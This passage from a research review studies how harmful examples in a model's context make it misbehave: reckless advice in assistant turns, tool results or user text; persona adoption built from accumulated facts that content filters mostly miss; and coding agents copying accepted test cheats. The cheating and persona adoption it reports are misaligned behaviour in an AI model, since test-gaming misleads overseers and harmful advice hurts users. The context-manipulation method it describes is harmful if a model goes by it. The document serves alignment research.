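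When the file contained an accepted cheat, 86% of agents running on GPT-4.1 cheated too. This fell to 80% when a header marked the file as for information only. Rejecting the cheat reduced cheating more than the header did, but didn't eliminate it. In one experiment on GPT-5.6 Luna, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, and 34% of the agents that then saw one in the file still cheated. By contrast, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

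The difference from Liu and colleagues' documents may be that the cheat was useful. It showed the agents how to pass a test they couldn't pass honestly, and the label suggested they would get away with it. Bad investment advice doesn't help answer a question about loneliness. Usefulness may matter even when the subject is the same. In another of Liu and colleagues' experiments, Gemini answered finance and sports questions after a search had retrieved a mixture of safe and harmful documents. It gave unsafe answers 1.0% of the time in finance and 2.6% in sports. When it was prompted to follow the behaviour in the documents, the rates rose to 18.8% and 54.5%.

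Vaid mostly measured on-topic adoption, but the cheating also carried over to a second programming problem in the same conversation, where the file was empty. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, against 32% of those that hadn't. Many agents in the first group had already cheated by then, so their own earlier conduct may have influenced them as well as their teammate's. Agents were no more likely to copy an accepted cheat when the file called it their own earlier attempt (72 of 84) than when it attributed the cheat to a teammate (84 of 84).

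### Susceptible models and the number of examples

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most susceptible model that Liu and colleagues tested. Grok 4.1 gave misaligned answers 10.9% of the time after financial demonstrations and 12.5% of the time after demonstrations of false beliefs. It gave none after documents. The effect was weak in Kimi K2.5, which gave misaligned answers 1.6% of the time after financial demonstrations and 6.2% of the time after demonstrations of false beliefs.

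GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned answers in either format, but the researchers collected only 32 answers from each model per format and subject. A model that gives misaligned answers 5% of the time would still give none in 32 about one time in five. An effect as large as Gemini's is therefore very unlikely in these models, but the test could easily have missed a small one.

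The open-weight models, which included Qwen models with 7 to 72 billion parameters and two Mistral models, showed no consistent difference between demonstrations and documents. Many refused to answer or became incoherent after long runs of reckless examples. Qwen3-32B with its reasoning switched off gave misaligned answers most often. After 128 sports examples, its rate was only slightly higher with demonstrations (9.6%) than with documents (7.7%).

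More examples didn't always make Gemini 3.1 Pro worse. The table gives the percentage of its coherent answers that were misaligned after different numbers of demonstrations:

| Number of examples | Financial advice | False beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40.6% | 3.3% |
| 4 | 39.7% | 16.1% |
| 8 | 39.7% | 14.3% |
| 16 | 27.4% | 17.2% |
| 32 | 9.4% | 15.6% |
| 48 | 14.1% | 9.4% |
| 64 | 7.8% | 12.7% |

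With financial advice, the effect was near its maximum at two examples and fell sharply after 16, as Gemini refused more often. Afonin and colleagues generally found more misalignment as they added examples, so the decline may not be typical. Liu and colleagues used only one set of examples for this test, and the drop could come from the particular examples added, the length of the prompt or the number of examples.

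## Whether the assistant's authorship adds to the spread

Labeling harmful answers as the assistant's own could increase their spread in two ways. The label might be enough by itself, because the model treats the answers as a record of its own conduct and behaves the same way on every subject. A developer could then cause this by inserting a few reckless answers into a history. Or the label might do little until some cue invites the model to continue, and then strengthen the effect of that cue. In that case, the same history would be mostly harmless until somebody asked the model to carry on.

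Liu and colleagues tested both possibilities with real assistant turns.

### The same answers in assistant turns and tool results

In one version, each original question was a user message and the harmful answer to it was a finished assistant turn. In the other, the assistant called a function, which returned the harmful answer as its output. The answers had the same wording and order in both versions. Each conversation ended with a user message, with or without the kind of request to continue used in the earlier experiments.

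The researchers used the same 35 test questions as in their comparison of four text layouts. They took five from each of seven public sets, each designed to bring out a particular bad trait, and again left out subjects such as money and danger. An answer that the judge counted as misaligned is therefore evidence of broad spread. Each model answered every question after three different sets of examples, giving 105 answers for each percentage below.

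| Model and examples | Assistant turns, no request | Assistant turns, request | Tool results, no request | Tool results, request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, finance | 4.8% | 52.4% | 0% | 44.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, sports | 1.0% | 45.7% | 1.0% | 45.7% |
| Grok 4.1, finance | 0% | 35.2% | 0% | 1.0% |
| Grok 4.1, sports | 0% | 19.0% | 0% | 1.9% |

Liu and colleagues ran this experiment only on models that had been clearly affected by demonstrations in a user's message, so the results don't show whether real assistant turns would affect more resistant models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

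### Authorship without a request

The rates in the first column are close to zero, so authorship alone did not make harmful answers spread. With no request, the two models together gave six misaligned answers out of 420 after harmful assistant turns, and one after tool results.

Five of the six came from Gemini after financial advice, so authorship could have a small effect in that model. But five answers against none is weak evidence. A difference that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time even if all the answers were independent, and they aren't, because each question appears three times. The researchers would have needed roughly 280 independent answers in each condition to reliably detect a real difference between 5% and 1%.

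The low rates are more striking because inserted turns can strongly affect answers on their own topic. In Camassa and Shiller's experiments, a run of inserted answers often outweighed an explicit instruction from the user. Liu and colleagues asked no questions about finance or sports in the role experiment, so Gemini might well have kept recommending reckless investments while it answered everything else sensibly. Assistant turns could therefore have a strong effect within a topic but spread only weakly to others.

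Some examples spread without any reported request to continue them. Berczi, Kim and colleagues, in *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, gave Llama 3.3 70B harmless facts about Hitler's life, written as questions with first-person answers. After about ten facts, the model began to identify as Hitler, and its average alignment score on five unrelated questions fell from about 92 to about 53 out of 100. On a broader set of 38 questions, the score fell less, from about 91 to 74. The post doesn't specify whether the answers were in real assistant turns, so it can't show an effect of authorship. The results still make it risky to generalise from Liu and colleagues' near-zero rates to every kind of example, because biographical facts together point to one famous person, whereas bad investment advice could come from almost anybody.

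### How much authorship strengthens the request

To test whether authorship makes a request to continue more effective, Liu and colleagues compared the effect of the request in the two roles. Let A₁ and A₀ be the misalignment rates after assistant turns with and without the request, and T₁ and T₀ the corresponding rates after tool results. The interaction is

Γ = (A₁ − A₀) − (T₁ − T₀)

If the request works equally well in both roles, Γ is about zero. If it works better after assistant turns, Γ is positive. For Grok with the financial examples,

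Γ = (35.2 − 0.0) − (1.0 − 0.0) = 34.2

and for Gemini with the same examples,

Γ = (52.4 − 4.8) − (44.8 − 0.0) = 47.6 − 44.8 = 2.8

The figures calculated from unrounded rates are 34.3 and 2.9 percentage points. The sports examples gave 17.1 points for Grok and exactly zero for Gemini. So Gemini continued the harmful behaviour about as readily from a tool's output as from its own apparent answers, while Grok continued it almost only from assistant turns.

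Grok's answers to a question about how society should treat criminals show how large the difference could be. When the examples were in assistant turns and the user asked it to continue, Grok recommended executing everyone immediately on conviction, however minor the crime. When the examples were in tool results and the user made the same request, Grok evidently recognized the pattern but declined to continue it, and recommended rehabilitation and fair courts. Because the user's request was the same both times, this also counts against the idea that the models were only obeying the user.

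Grok's interactions aren't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Answers to questions about the same trait tend to resemble each other, so the researchers tested whether the difference was consistent across the seven traits. Their test reverses the sign of the result for every possible combination of traits, 128 in all, and counts how often the total is at least as large as the real one. This gave p = .031 for both finance and sports. Correcting for the three effects tested in each subject raised the p-values to .094 for finance and .063 for sports.

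With only seven traits, the test had little chance of producing a clearer result. The lowest possible p value is 2/128, or about .016, which rises to .047 after the strictest correction, so even a perfectly consistent effect would only just have passed the .05 threshold. The estimated effects are large, and their 95% intervals exclude zero (14.3 to 61.0 points for finance and 5.7 to 36.2 for sports), but intervals based on so few traits and sets of examples are often too narrow. Grok's difference is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

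### What the human rater found

The Gemini result has a different weakness, because the model judge found less misalignment than a person who rated some of the answers without knowing the conditions. Of 11 Gemini answers that came after a request, the rater considered all 11 misaligned and the judge only two. Of six Grok answers that came after assistant turns with a request, the rater considered two misaligned and the judge one. Neither found any misalignment in five Grok answers that came after tool results with a request, or in 16 answers from the two models without a request.

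The sample was chosen to include borderline cases, so it can't be used to correct the percentages. But Gemini's true rates after a request may be well above the judge's 45 to 52%. If they are close to 100% in both roles, authorship could hardly raise them, and we would expect an interaction of zero even if the assistant's label did make Gemini more willing to continue. A weaker request that Gemini followed only some of the time would be a better test.

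### Is the assistant label adding, or the tool label subtracting?

Grok's result has at least two explanations. The assistant label might make Grok more likely to continue the harmful answers, or the tool label might make it less likely to, perhaps because its developers trained it to be cautious with outside material. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it compares assistant turns only with tool results.

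Suppose the researchers had also put the same answers in the user's message, with rates U₁ and U₀ with and without the request. The interaction would then split into two parts:

Γ = [(A₁ − A₀) − (U₁ − U₀)] + [(U₁ − U₀) − (T₁ − T₀)]

The part before the plus sign is what assistant turns add to the spread compared with the user's message, and the part after it is how much the tool label reduces the spread. For Grok's financial answers the total is 34.3 points, but either part could account for all of it. If Grok continued text in a user's message as readily as its own apparent answers, authorship would add nothing to the spread, and the tool label would account for the whole difference.

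### Assistant turns compared with text and an open slot

Liu and colleagues did test text in a user's message on the same 35 questions, in the experiment with four layouts. They don't compare those results with the role experiment, but the comparison bears directly on whether assistant turns spread further. The rates for Gemini were as follows:

| Where the harmful answers were | Finance | Sports |
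|---|---|---|
| Text in a user's message, with an open answer slot | 53.3–58.1% | 55.2–67.6% |
| Text in a user's message, as documents | 0% | 0–11.4% |
| Real assistant turns, no request | 4.8% | 1.0% |
| Real assistant turns, with a request | 52.4% | 45.7% |

In each of the four layouts, demonstrations with an open slot led to more misaligned answers than documents did, by 51 to 68 percentage points. None of these prompts asked Gemini to imitate anything. Real assistant turns without a request led to at most 4.8% misaligned answers, although their label should have made the answers in them look most like Gemini's own.

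This is the opposite of what we would expect if examples always spread further from assistant turns than from a user's message, since assistant turns would then have produced rates above 50% here.

The comparison is only suggestive because the prompts differed in more than the label. The text version ended with an open slot, which strongly cues the model to continue, whereas in the role experiment a real user message followed the finished turns. The two versions also differed in their markers and message boundaries.

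The final message might matter as well. Liu and colleagues describe the version without a request as neutral but don't give its wording. Gemini could continue the earlier behaviour after a bare question, whereas an introduction that set the question apart from the earlier answers could discourage it. Liu and colleagues also don't say whether both experiments used the same three sets of examples. The demonstrations worked in every layout and with all ten sets in the main experiment, so different examples are unlikely to explain a gap of around 50 points, and the wording of the final message could explain much more of it.

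All these results are compatible with the weaker claim that assistant turns spread further than other text when both have an equally strong cue. The open slot might be a stronger cue than a real conversation normally contains. If so, a user who pastes in a transcript with a blank at the end could influence Gemini more than a developer who edits its past answers, even though the past answers have more influence once someone asks Gemini to continue them.

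### Implied and stated authorship

A model can also be told directly who wrote something, as in "this was your earlier answer". Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models judge an action more leniently when its place in the conversation implies that it is theirs than when it is only labelled as theirs.

Telling a model who wrote something does affect its answers in other tasks. In *Who Flips?* (2026), seven models changed their answers more often when the prompt presented a counterargument as their own earlier reasoning than when it named no source. The average increase was 7.1 percentage points, but Llama-3.1-8B's was only 0.5. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, gave eight models moral dilemmas, then showed each model a position it had not favoured, described as the previous answer of the model itself, the user or another AI. Positions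 presented as the model's own generally had more influence.

These experiments measured how models rate an action or revise a judgement, not whether a trait spreads to unrelated questions. The nearest evidence on spread is a text log in which Liu and colleagues attributed the harmful answers to an assistant. The log had little effect until they added a request. Nothing in it identified Gemini as that assistant, so a direct statement might have a larger effect.

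### Adding a user arm

The role experiment needs a user arm, in which the same harmful answers appear in the user's message. A single user message could present the eight questions and answers as a finished transcript, leaving no question for the assistant to answer, and end with "Please keep this in mind." The assistant replies "Noted." and the user asks an unrelated question in a new message. In the assistant arm, the eight exchanges are real turns, followed by the same request, the same "Noted." and the same final question. Both arms then have one harmless assistant turn just before the test. The tool arm can follow the same plan.

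A fourth arm would repeat the user's transcript and add a sentence saying the model wrote the answers. Comparing this arm with the plain transcript would measure the effect of stating authorship, and comparing it with the assistant arm would show whether real assistant turns have an effect beyond that statement.

The researchers would run every arm with three kinds of final message: the question alone, the question followed by a typed open slot, and the question with an explicit request to continue. A typed slot looks odd after real assistant turns, but it would help explain the gap between Liu and colleagues' two experiments. If real turns with a slot produced misaligned answers about half the time, the missing slot would be the likely reason Liu and colleagues found low rates with real turns. If the rates stayed near zero, something about real turns would be weakening the effect.

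With the question alone, A₀ − U₀ measures the effect of authorship. For each cue, (A₁ − A₀) − (U₁ − U₀) measures how much authorship strengthens the cue's effect. The explicit request should be mild enough that Gemini follows it perhaps a third of the time in the user arm, which leaves room for the rate to rise or fall in the other arms. A second set of conversations with safe answers would show whether the cues cause misalignment by themselves.

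Three sets of examples and seven traits are too few to measure the interaction well. With ten sets, four arms, three final messages and 35 questions, each model would give 4,200 answers per subject, and the lowest possible p value in a test across the sets would be about .002. The test should also include questions about finance or sports, to find out whether assistant turns strengthen on-topic adoption without increasing broad spread. People would also need to rate a random sample from every condition, because the model judge seems to miss the most misalignment in the conditions that have the most.

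## Past turns as evidence of who the assistant is

Liu and colleagues found that harmful answers in assistant turns hardly spread until a user asked the model to continue them. There is a simple argument that they should have spread anyway, and further than the same answers in a user's message:

1. To answer a question, a model infers from the context what sort of character is answering, and writes what that character would write.
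2. Assistant turns are samples of that character's behaviour, but examples in a user's message may describe someone else.
3. A character's traits show on every subject, including subjects the examples never touch.

If these premises hold, a few reckless answers about savings should make a model respond more recklessly to a lonely person. The effect should be stronger when those answers appear as the assistant's own past turns than when the user pastes them in as text.

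### Sources and objections

The first premise comes from *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), which argues that a language model learns to simulate many characters from ordinary text and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant. The paper applies this mostly to training, but the idea began with text in the model's context. In 2021, before chat models were common, Askell and others gave a base model fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant, and the model could then play that assistant for new users.

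A modern chat model might no longer infer its character in this way, because training has already settled it. Some of its behaviour may have little to do with character. When a user asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it agreed in its reasoning, denied it in its answer, and then agreed again. Marks and colleagues think the model was trying to combine conflicting beliefs about the Assistant, but it could also have been answering "no" out of habit because the question looked like a trick. If examples only trigger such habits, there is no reason to expect their effects to spread to other subjects.

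The second premise follows from the format of a chat. The Assistant is by definition the character who speaks in the assistant turns, and the user is someone else. But Afonin and colleagues got broad spread from examples in a user's message, so the models they tested did not simply disregard those examples because someone else wrote them. The assistant's preferences can also affect what a model writes as the user. Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 finish a user's sentence about a coin toss. Heads meant the assistant would get a probability problem, and tails meant it would have to write a program for poisoning a city's water. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%.

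Research on emergent misalignment supports the third premise. Wang et al. (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, compared a model's internal activity before and after harmful fine-tuning. They found several misaligned persona features, including a "toxic persona" feature that most strongly controlled the harmful answers. According to Marks and colleagues, the same feature is active when a model reads quotations from morally questionable characters. However, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, question whether the persona is consistent. If it isn't, bad advice on one subject poorly predicts what the model will do on another.

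### How quickly the evidence adds up

A calculation with invented numbers shows why authorship could matter so much. Suppose that, before the model reads any examples, the odds are 1000 to 1 against the assistant being a reckless character, X. Suppose also that each reckless answer is four times as likely to come from X as from the ordinary assistant. By Bayes' rule, each example then multiplies the odds of X by four, so after k examples they are

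4ᵏ / 1000

The odds are 256 to 1000 after four examples and 1024 to 1000 after five. The probability of X rises fairly suddenly, from 6% after three examples to 20% after four, 51% after five and 80% after six.

This assumes that the assistant certainly wrote the examples. Suppose instead that it wrote all of them with probability s, and that otherwise they came from someone else who resembles X. If the assistant is X, the examples are equally likely whoever wrote them. If the assistant is ordinary, they are just as likely as before when the other person wrote them, but 4ᵏ times less likely when the assistant did. The strength of the evidence for X is the ratio of the two probabilities:

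E(k) = 4ᵏ / (s + (1 − s)·4ᵏ)

This never exceeds 1/(1 − s), however many examples there are. The table shows how much the examples multiply the odds of X:

| Number of examples | s = 1 | s = 0.9 | s = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3.08 | 1.23 |
| 3 | 64 | 8.77 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 9.91 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 10.00 | 1.33 |

More examples make it more certain that their author is reckless, but not that their author is the assistant. Even at s = 0.9, the odds against X never fall below 100 to 1. To reach even odds, the model would have to be more than 99.9% sure that the assistant wrote the examples. Correct attribution therefore limits how much a model can learn about itself from user-supplied examples, however many there are.

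The limit depends on the examples having a single author. If the model judged each one separately, the evidence would keep growing, and at s = 0.25 the odds would tip after 34 examples. The factor of four also depends on what the user asked. Marks and colleagues point out that insecure code suggests malice when nobody requested it, but only obedience when somebody did. Similarly, a reckless answer to a plain question about savings is stronger evidence than the same answer to a user who wanted a wild gamble.

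Text in a user's message with an open slot affected Gemini far more than real assistant turns without a request. This is consistent with the calculation, because s is the probability that whoever wrote the examples is also the one answering now. An open slot prompts the model to write that person's next answer, which puts s close to 1 even though the user supplied the text. The slot may also weaken the prior, because training establishes a strong one for the assistant but not for an unnamed person in a pasted transcript. If the odds against that person being reckless were only 10 to 1, two examples would make recklessness more likely than not.

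### A narrower explanation of the same answers

The open slot doesn't explain why real assistant turns spread so little. For those turns, s should be close to 1, and eight examples should be plenty. The model may find a narrower explanation for the examples. Berczi and colleagues suggest that a model weighs broad personas against "narrow patches", such as a different answer to one particular question.

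Suppose a model starts with odds of 1000 to 10 to 1 that the assistant is ordinary, reckless only about money, or reckless about everything. Suppose also that either reckless assistant is four times as likely as the ordinary one to produce each example of reckless financial advice. After five examples, the odds are 1000 to 10,240 to 1024. If each assistant always acted in character, the model would give reckless financial advice 92% of the time, but reckless advice on other subjects only 8% of the time.

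More financial examples would hardly change the second figure. Both reckless assistants would be equally likely to give those answers, so the broadly reckless one stays ten times less likely than the narrowly reckless one, and broad spread can't go above about 9%. Reckless answers about medicine or diving would raise the figure much more, because an assistant that is reckless only about money would be unlikely to give them. If the argument from personas is right, a varied set of assistant turns should therefore spread further than an equally long set on one subject. Strong on-topic adoption with almost no broad spread would also fit the argument, and is a possible reading of Liu and colleagues' results.

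### Belief curves in real models

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, measured how such evidence adds up. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 exchanges in chat format. In each, the user asked whether a statement was something the model would say, and the assistant answered as a chosen persona, such as a psychopath, a narcissist or someone who believes that life has no meaning. Half of the persona's answers were "Yes" and half were "No", so the model couldn't match them by repeating one word.

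As the number of examples grew, the probability of the persona's answer to a new question rose slowly, then quickly, and then levelled off. Bigelow and colleagues describe this S-shaped curve with the formula

log odds = b + γ·N^(1−α) + a·m

where N is the number of examples, b is the model's initial belief, γ is the strength of the evidence and α is a discount on later examples. The last term covers steering, in which researchers add a fixed pattern of strength m to the model's activations, and a measures its effect. Without steering or a discount, the formula is the same as the calculation above, with b = −log 1000 and γ = log 4. A discount can make a large difference. If α were 0.5, the odds would tip at the 25th example instead of the fifth.

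The formula's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities on data left out of the fitting. Steering moved the curve left or right, as a change in the model's initial belief should.

The examples were in assistant turns, but the test questions were of the same kind as the examples, so this is on-topic adoption. The researchers also did not test the examples in a user's message. The same type of curve fitted a task with no persona, in which the model learned scrambled labels for sentences from financial news. The curve is good evidence that examples accumulate as the calculation assumes, but much weaker evidence that the model is drawing conclusions about a character.

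*Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that, over long dialogues, seven models kept to their personas less and less and returned to their default behaviour. The formula can't easily explain this, because if every answer in character were further evidence for the character, a persona should become firmer as a conversation goes on. Discounting later examples would slow the growth of the evidence, but it wouldn't make the persona fade.

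### Traces of a persona inside the model

Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, looked for the belief itself in the activations of the same Llama model. Their prompt listed up to 128 first-person statements from one persona and ended with "Another statement about myself:". They described the model's internal state as a mixture of three personas. The share of the persona that the statements came from rose from a third with no statements to 0.95 with 128.

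This looks very much like a model inferring who is speaking. But the statements were in a list, not in assistant turns, and the closing words invited the model to speak as their author. The ordinary assistant wasn't one of the three options, so the shares can't measure how far Llama had moved from it. Yan and colleagues observed these activations in Llama but did not test whether changing them would change its answers.

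Chen and others provided causal evidence in 2025 with their work on "persona vectors", directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as evil or sycophancy. According to Marks and colleagues, pushing the activations along one of these directions produces the trait, and system prompts, training data and examples of the trait in the context all shift the activations along it. So examples can probably act at least partly on general traits, not just on answers to similar questions. Whether they do so more strongly in assistant turns is a separate question.

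### Evidence from nonsense questions

Examples of bad advice give a model something to copy, so it is hard to tell copying from inference. Radmard (2025), in *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes*, avoided this problem by using answers that contain no advice. A prompt assigned the model a persona that gave either good or bad advice in one area, such as medicine. The model answered some safety questions, then nonsensical yes-or-no questions, such as whether teaspoons would whistle symphonies when magnets learn origami. The two personas differed in how likely they were to say yes. Radmard chose the questions with the clearest differences and put them, with one persona's answers, into the history of a new conversation.

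In Mistral Small 24B, answers from the bad adviser usually made bad advice more likely than random answers to the same questions did. The effect also spread beyond the area in which the persona had been reckless. A "yes" about teaspoons has no harmful content, so the most natural explanation is that the model inferred something about who gave the answers. The result supports the first premise well, although Radmard selected the questions to maximize the effect. Radmard measured the effect by the probability that the model assigned to prewritten good and bad answers, so the effect on what the model writes could be small.

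The effect reversed in Mistral when Radmard removed the persona prompt before collecting the yes and no answers. The model then had dangerous advice in its history and no instruction that explained it. Radmard suggests that this may have put the model into a "defensive" persona, which showed in its answers to the nonsense questions. If so, inserted harmful turns might sometimes make a model more careful instead of giving it a harmful character, which could help explain why they spread so little on their own.

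### Facts about one person's life

In the experiment with harmless facts about Hitler's life, Berczi and colleagues found that the rate at which Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as Hitler rose along an S-shaped curve as the number of facts grew. The rate passed 50% at about six facts and reached nearly 100% by 15.

In a later paper, Kim, Berczi and Ududec presented such facts to models as "ordinary conversational turns", presumably a question from the user and an answer from the assistant. They tested nine personas on thirteen models, and adoption of the identity passed 50% within three to ten facts. Harmless personas caused almost no misalignment even when fully adopted, but models given harmful personas voiced those characters' typical views on unrelated questions up to 80% of the time. The third premise predicts this result, since the behaviour that spreads depends on the character and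 not on anything harmful in the facts. Content filters flagged only 3% of the inputs with accumulated facts, compared with 24 to 33% of direct instructions to the same effect.

It is less clear how far alignment fell in the original experiment. Berczi and colleagues give a score of about 53 for Llama in their summary, which corresponds to about ten facts, while in their main text they report alignment of only 20 to 30% with 32 facts. Both figures could be right, but the post repeats the figure of 53 without giving the number of facts. The five test questions included what the model would do as ruler of the world and what it thought about gender roles. Such questions are more likely than most to elicit Hitler's opinions, which probably explains the smaller drop on the broader set of 38 questions.

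Up to 90 examples about German cities, Israeli dishes or bird names had almost no effect and did not give the models a new persona, although fine-tuning on the same material had changed models. Berczi and colleagues conclude that the examples must fit a coherent character that is well represented in the model's training data, so examples of bad financial advice may have an effect more like that of the bird names than that of Hitler's biography.

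Models can also keep two characters apart within one context. In another experiment, the researchers put tags around the facts about Hitler and mixed them with an equal number of untagged answers from an ordinary AI, such as that it had no birthplace. When the next question had tags, the model answered as Hitler almost every time. Without tags, it stayed closer to the ordinary assistant. Moving the tags to the AI's answers reversed the pattern. A model that can tie a character to a pair of tags could perhaps also tie one to a subject, and so be reckless only in conversations about money.

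### The same facts in a user's message

None of these experiments put the facts in a user's message, but a reader of the post by Berczi and colleagues tried something close to it. The reader gave Llama 3.3 70B 15 of the questions and answers as text in a single user message, followed by a question about gender roles. In one reply, the model wrote that the user seemed to be piecing together a profile of somebody. In another, it wrote that "the individual in question" appeared to hold traditional views, then gave its own neutral answer. In the team's runs, the same model claimed to be Hitler almost every time after 15 facts.

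The second premise predicts this difference, because the facts were about a third person in the user's message and about the speaker in the conversation. But the reader posted only two replies and didn't run the same test with assistant turns. The message also ended with a question and no open answer slot, which gave the model less of a cue to continue as Hitler. The team replied that it had seen the same kind of response in its own experiments, where some answers were in the third person and others made clear that the model was imitating someone. Placement may change how often this happens, but two replies are too few to measure the effect.

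### Role-play and adoption

The reader suspected that the models were following an implied instruction to play a part, and the team largely agreed. The team thought that such examples lead a model to infer that the user wants a particular persona and to guess which one. The result is mostly role-play, although many models still take on the persona's characteristic behaviour.

If that is right, the second premise is much weaker. Past turns would then be evidence of what the user wants rather than of who the assistant is, and a user's own message shows what they want at least as well. The role-play account therefore predicts little advantage for assistant turns once the user has made a clear request, as Liu and colleagues found in Gemini. It fits Grok less well, because the same request hardly worked on Grok after tool results.

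To distinguish a model that is playing a character from one that has taken on its identity, researchers can put the model in situations where an actor would drop the part. Berczi, Kim and colleagues assembled 30 tests in *Personascope*, and some of them do this. One asks the model to step out of any character it has been playing and say who it is. Another lets a character from before the computer age solve a problem in Python, then asks about the limits of its knowledge. An actor can admit the anachronism, but one model that the team had fine-tuned to be Voldemort insisted that it must have mastered Python on its travels. Other tests ask for harmful help, to see whether the character's values affect what the model will do.

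By these standards, examples in the context produced only a shallow persona. After 32 examples, GPT-4.1 introduced itself as Lord Voldemort but refused to say how a leader could silence critical journalists. The team classed all 24 of its combinations of models, personas and plain in-context examples as surface role-play. The models readily used the character's name but dropped it when asked to, though Claude Haiku 4.5 barely changed.

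A two-sentence system prompt from the developer saying who the model was had more influence than 32 of the model's apparent past answers. With GPT-4.1, it produced a Voldemort that recommended turning the public against the journalists. This counts against the argument that past turns are especially persuasive. But the system prompt's effect differs a lot between models. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how fully a model adopts a persona, Llama 3.3 70B reached 0.96 with the system prompt, while Claude Haiku 4.5 reached only 0.35.

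The tests are sensitive to wording. Models with a tag-dependent persona acknowledged playing a part 95% of the time when the question was leading, but 45% when it was open. Most of the scores come from only eight samples per test. Berczi and colleagues never found that a model's values changed greatly unless it also adopted the character's identity, but nearly all their runs began with a particular character. Reckless advice about savings doesn't name anyone, so a model could become more reckless while still calling itself an assistant.

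Another way to tell whether a model is acting a persona or has adopted it is to look at what the model treats as true. A model playing Aristotle will say that the Sun orbits the Earth. Sturgeon, Africa and Black study whether the model's internal representation of the truth also changes, or only its words. They compare personas created by prompts, in-context examples and several kinds of training.

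Whether the model was playing a role makes no difference to someone who receives harmful advice, but it matters to a developer who wants to stop that advice. A role should be easy to end, as it was for Gemini 3 Pro when Afonin and colleagues told it to put safety first. Researchers could ask a model to answer as it normally would, once after reckless assistant turns and once after the same examples in a user's message. The comparison would show whether the change is harder to undo when the examples are labeled as the assistant's turns, even if that label doesn't make the change more common.

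## Whether role separation protects the assistant's identity

Reckless answers about savings are evidence about the assistant only if the model takes them to be the assistant's. If the same answers appear in a user's message, a model with good role separation should read them as something the user wrote or copied from elsewhere. They might be evidence about what the user wants or what some other adviser is like, but not about the assistant, so they would not change its persona.

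This protection argument holds only if instruction tuning teaches models to weigh text by its role and models perceive that role correctly. Tuning does seem to change how much weight models give each role, though the evidence concerns what they believe rather than how they behave. The evidence on perception is worse for the argument, because some models seem to mistake text that merely sounds like the assistant for the assistant's own.

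### What instruction tuning does to each role

Han, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation*, tested models on 1,464 multiple-choice questions, each paired with a passage arguing for a wrong option. They put the passage under either the user label or the assistant label and counted how often the models chose that option. For example, the first state in the United States was Delaware, but the passage for that question argues for Virginia on the grounds that English settlers founded Jamestown there in 1607.

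The question came in one user turn, the passage in a turn of its own, and the request for an answer in a last user turn. Only the label on the passage changed, so the comparison comes close to isolating authorship, although the user version has three user turns in a row. The measure was

susceptibility = 100 × |K ∩ W| / |K|

where K is the set of questions that the model answers correctly without a passage, and W is the set where it picks the passage's wrong option after reading it. Questions that the model would have got wrong anyway don't count.

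The researchers tested four small open models, both as base models and after instruction tuning. On questions that people had typed into Google, the susceptibility rates were as follows:

| Model | Base, assistant turn | Base, user turn | Tuned, assistant turn | Tuned, user turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 66.4% | 52.3% | 47.0% | 77.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.9% | 52.7% | 88.2% | 92.4% |
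| Mistral-7B | 62.4% | 54.6% | 82.9% | 84.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.7% | 68.6% | 86.0% | 84.6% |

All four base models followed the passage more often under the assistant label, both on these questions and on the other two sets. We would expect this from a text predictor. Base models have no chat template, so the researchers typed the role names by hand and ended the text with "Assistant" and the start of an answer. Under the assistant label, the passage and the answer had the same named author, and an author who has just argued for Virginia will probably answer "Virginia".

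After tuning, three of the four models followed the passage most often when it came from the user, while Qwen2.5-7B still followed it slightly more often when it came from the assistant. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini also followed the passage most often when it came from the user (for GPT-4o, 55.6% from the user against 27.6% from the assistant). All these models date from 2024, and current ones may behave differently.

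Han and colleagues describe the change as a shift of influence from the assistant to the user, but that description fits only Llama-3-8B well. In the other three models, tuning also made the passage more persuasive in the assistant turn, by 7 to 22 percentage points on these questions, though the gain was larger in the user turn. One reason may be that the system prompt told the models to answer "based on the document" and instruction tuning trains models to follow instructions, so a tuned model that picked Virginia was partly following the system prompt, whichever turn the passage was in.

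In some models, the user turn's advantage also shrank as the passage grew. For Llama-3-8B on a set of yes-or-no questions, the gap between the roles was 22.1 points with one paragraph, 8.1 with two and 4.9 with three. Nearly all of the change came from the assistant turn, where susceptibility rose from 63.4% to 78.8%. With three paragraphs, Llama-3.1-8B followed the assistant turn more often than the user turn. On the same questions, however, GPT-4o's gap grew from 16.2 to 21.8 points. A run of demonstrations is usually longer than one paragraph, so the extra weight on user text might be smaller there, but results from passages about a single fact are weak evidence of how a model handles a run of examples.

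### Believing a passage and copying a behaviour

Role separation could protect the assistant's identity even if user text has extra influence, because a model can accept a user's claim without learning anything about the assistant. The value of a claim about Delaware depends on whether its source is well informed, and anyone might be. Reckless advice, however, is evidence about the assistant's persona only if the assistant gave it. Tuning could therefore make the user a more trusted source of facts and still leave the assistant's turns as the only evidence about the assistant.

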